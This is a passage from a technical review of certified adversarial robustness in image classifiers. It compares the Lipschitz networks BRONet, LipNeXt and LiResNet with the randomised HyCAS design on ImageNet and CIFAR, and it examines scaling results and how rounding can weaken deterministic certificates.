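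Extra training data helped more than any of these changes. LiResNet's developers had left generated images out of their ImageNet training because earlier work had found diminishing returns. Lai and colleagues generated two million images with a diffusion model and used them for half of each training batch. This raised BRONet to 52.3% clean and 40.7% certified accuracy. The same training raised LiResNet's certified accuracy by 3.1 points.

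### LipNeXt

Hu and colleagues designed LipNeXt to make much larger Lipschitz networks affordable. BRONet has to compute its orthogonal weights from V at every training step. LipNeXt stores orthogonal matrices and updates them by rotation:

X → X · exp(A).

Here A is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A, and exp is the matrix exponential. In the 2×2 case, A has zeros on the diagonal and −θ and θ elsewhere, and exp(A) is a rotation by θ. Rotating an orthogonal matrix gives another orthogonal matrix, so the matrix can stay orthogonal throughout training.

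The exponential is an infinite series, I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + ..., and is slow to compute accurately. Large networks need small training steps, so A is small and the first few terms are usually enough. Hu and colleagues stop at the A² term if the size of A (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05, and keep more terms for larger steps. At the end of each pass through the data, they replace every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one, which removes the accumulated error.

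LipNeXt has no convolutions. To combine information from neighbouring positions, each block shifts a sixteenth of the channels one step in each of four directions (up, down, left and right) and leaves the other three-quarters in place. Values that leave one edge of the grid re-enter at the opposite edge, so the shift only rearranges them and preserves vector lengths exactly. Without shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel gave 67.4%, perhaps because positional information is then lost.

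Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a convolution treating each channel separately preserves lengths only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift, with or without a change of sign. Their proof has a gap, and the theorem fails on very small images. For example, the kernel (⅔, ⅔, −⅓) also preserves lengths on a three-pixel-wide image with wrap-around edges.

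The theorem does hold for the small kernels that networks normally use. A length-preserving kernel must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. A kernel with two or more non-zero entries doesn't meet this condition, because a copy can be shifted until only its first non-zero entry overlaps the original's last, and the product of those two entries is not zero. The image must be wide enough to prevent any other overlap, and a 16×16 grid is wide enough for a 3×3 kernel. The certificates don't depend on the theorem, because shifts preserve lengths whether or not it holds.

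The activation function takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. It is closely related to MinMax, which sorts pairs of units, because rotating a pair by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of one unit and rotating back has the same effect. On CIFAR-10, the network certified 73.2% of images with the new function and 72.7% with MinMax.

Each block applies an orthogonal matrix, the shift, another orthogonal matrix and the activation function. Graphics processors do these operations quickly, even in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. On eight H100 processors, LipNeXt with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes for a pass through ImageNet, while BRONet with 86 million parameters took 10.5 minutes.

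### ImageNet results at two radii

The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy on full-size ImageNet. Hu and colleagues supplied the LiResNet result at radius 1.

| Network | Parameters | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 86 million | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% / 37.6% | not given |
| BRONet with generated data | 86 million | 52.3% / 40.7% | not given |
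| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt leads by 3 points of certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, but that comparison leaves out BRONet's result with generated data. Against that result, the larger LipNeXt leads by only 0.5 points, with 23 times as many parameters, and the smaller one trails by 0.4 points. Chance alone could produce a difference of about half a point on 50,000 images. LipNeXt's lead in clean accuracy is much larger, at 4.7 points.

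LipNeXt used no generated images on ImageNet, so the two approaches might well work together. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, making LipNeXt larger eventually lowered certified accuracy while clean accuracy kept rising, and generated images corrected this.

At radius 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy was 8.2 points higher than LiResNet's, and its clean accuracy was 22.2 points higher. LiResNet certified three-quarters of the images it classified correctly, while the larger LipNeXt certified 55%. LiResNet may therefore have sacrificed more clean accuracy than necessary, and different training settings might have narrowed the gap.

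Each radius also needs its own network. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt with radii that rose to 1.5 times the test radius, so the network for radius 1 had to meet a much stricter requirement throughout training. Its clean accuracy is 16 points lower than that of the network for 36/255, so no single network has both 57.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1.

Even the larger LipNeXt is well behind smoothing at radius 1, where Carlini and colleagues certified 54.3% of images with probabilistic certificates.

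### Width and depth on 400 classes

To study the effect of size, Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt networks for radius 1 on 400 random ImageNet classes. They first fixed the depth at 32 blocks and varied the width (the number of channels). Each step in the table doubles the number of parameters, from about 64 million to a billion.

| Width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Gain in certified accuracy |
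|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% | |
| 1,456 | 43.5% | 24.5% | 1.6 points |
| 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% | 1.7 points |
| 2,896 | 48.5% | 28.2% | 2.0 points |
| 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% | 1.8 points |

The gains from increasing the width were still steady at a billion parameters. The researchers then fixed the width at 2,048 and varied the depth, again doubling the number of parameters each time.

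| Blocks | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Gain in certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30.7% | 22.4% | |
| 16 | 43.5% | 24.7% | 2.3 points |
| 32 | 45.8% | 26.2% | 1.5 points |
| 64 | 47.0% | 26.9% | 0.7 points |
| 128 | 47.5% | 26.8% | −0.1 points |

Here the gains shrank and then stopped. Hu and colleagues also compared five network shapes, each with a billion parameters. The best, with 32 blocks, certified 30.0% of images, compared with 29.6% for 64 blocks and 28.6% for eight.

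The evidence about depth is less reliable than it looks. For the network with 128 blocks and a width of 2,048, Hu and colleagues report 26.8% certified accuracy in one experiment and 28.9% in another, and they don't explain the difference. If the higher figure is right, going from 64 to 128 blocks added two points, so depth was still helping. If training runs can differ this much, the 0.4-point advantage of 32 blocks over 64 means little. Such variation is less likely to explain the steady rise with width.

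On all 1,000 classes, doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy by 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 points at 36/255. If each further doubling also added 1.3 points at radius 1, LipNeXt would need about 25 more to match Carlini and colleagues' 54.3%, so larger networks alone are not a realistic way to close the gap.

### Rounding and approximate orthogonality

These certificates are deterministic, but they are proved for exact arithmetic. A real network rounds its weights and logits, so its layers may stretch changes in their input slightly more than the proof assumes, and these errors multiply with depth. The larger layers of a 32-block LipNeXt amount to 64 matrix multiplications. If each one could stretch a vector by a factor of 1.001, the Lipschitz bound for the whole network would be about 1.07 instead of 1, and every certified radius would be about 7%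 too large.

Stopping the exponential series early is probably harmless. In any plane that A rotates, stopping at A² lengthens vectors by a factor of at most 1 + θ⁴/8, where θ is the angle. At the largest step for which Hu and colleagues stop there, the error is about two parts in ten million. Even if every step in a pass through ImageNet made an error this large in the same direction, the total would be about 0.02%. Stopping at A³ or A⁴ slightly shortens vectors, which cannot invalidate a certificate. The correction at the end of each pass removes the accumulated error.

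Low-precision arithmetic is a more serious concern. Rounding the entries of an orthogonal 4,096×4,096 matrix to bfloat16 would raise its largest stretch factor from 1 to roughly 1.002, on a simple estimate that treats the rounding errors as random. Over 64 multiplications, the Lipschitz bound would rise by up to 14%, and a certificate for a radius of 0.141 would guarantee only 0.124. The true effect is probably smaller, because successive layers are unlikely to stretch the same direction most, but a proof cannot assume this.

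An error of this size would matter for close comparisons. BRONet's certified accuracy on ImageNet falls by 9.7 points when the radius doubles from 36/255, so requiring a 14% larger radius would lower it by about 1.4 points. A similar drop for LipNeXt would exceed its 0.5-point lead, but LipNeXt would keep most of its certified accuracy.

Hu and colleagues say they trained LipNeXt in bfloat16, but they do not give the precision used for certification or measure how close the final matrices are to orthogonal. When they removed the correction at the end of each pass, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%. This is evidence that the correction helps training, but it does not show that the certificates are valid. The 72.3% is also uncertain, because it is less safe to assume that every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1 without the correction.

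LiResNet has a different weakness. It estimates each layer's constant with the power method, which repeatedly applies the layer to a vector until the vector lines up with the direction the layer stretches most. The estimate approaches the true constant from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Suppose a layer stretches one direction by 1 and another by 0.9, and the starting vector lies halfway between them. The initial estimate is 0.951, and five rounds raise it to 0.990. Underestimating the constant by 1% in each of 12 layers would make the radius 13% too large. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* does not report how closely its estimates converged. The same uncertainty applies to the early layers of BRONet.

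Some older orthogonal layers are not always orthogonal in practice. Lai and colleagues found that LOT's iterative approximation could converge to a non-orthogonal matrix from a common choice of starting weights, even after 50 iterations, five times the recommended number. They also cite earlier work showing that SOC, which truncates an exponential series, can produce layers with a Lipschitz constant above 1. BRONet's formula needs no iterative approximation, so it avoids this source of error, though it is still subject to ordinary rounding.

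To check BRONet's certificates, Lai and colleagues confirmed that accuracy under AutoAttack was never below certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. This check would expose a gross mistake in the proof or the code, but not a radius 5% too large, because the two accuracies were at least six points apart. They report no such test on ImageNet.

Better checks would take little computation compared with training. After training, one could use 64-bit arithmetic to compute the most that each weight matrix can stretch a vector, then use the product of these factors in the certificate instead of assuming it is 1. Hu and colleagues already carry out the necessary decomposition at the end of every pass. The certificate also needs to allow for rounding error in the logits. This error is tiny in 32-bit arithmetic, which supports Voráček and Hein's expectation that rounding matters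 little for Lipschitz networks. However, bfloat16 is about 65,000 times coarser. Its numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.008 apart, while a certificate at 36/255 needs a margin of only about 0.2.

### HyCAS and internal randomness

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) presents HyCAS, a design that applies a random attention mask after each Lipschitz layer, strengthening some features and weakening others. The certificate applies to the logits averaged over the network's randomness. These averaged logits have a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, so a margin m certifies a radius of m/(2√2), half of what the same margin gives when the constant is 1.

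Averaging does not weaken a Lipschitz guarantee. If the logits of every version of the network change by at most twice the size of the perturbation, so do the averaged logits. But the mask also depends on the image, so a valid proof must limit both the mask's size and how quickly it can change. Otherwise, a tiny change in the image could switch the mask of a feature with the value 5 from 0 to 1, and the output would jump by 5.

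A deployed system can usually only estimate the average from a limited number of runs, so its certificate is probabilistic and needs a confidence margin like the one in smoothing. The Lipschitz bound still helps because it doesn't require the network to recognise images under heavy noise.

The paper reports that HyCAS has higher certified accuracy than several smoothing methods at every radius tested, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and medical images. In one comparison, the gain was 10.1 points at radius 0 and 18.2 points at radius 0.75, so HyCAS did more than raise clean accuracy. It also outperformed two deterministic designs, LOT and SLL. Both are older than BRONet and LipNeXt, and their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 is about six points lower than BRONet's. Beating them is therefore weak evidence that HyCAS would outperform the best deterministic networks on ImageNet.
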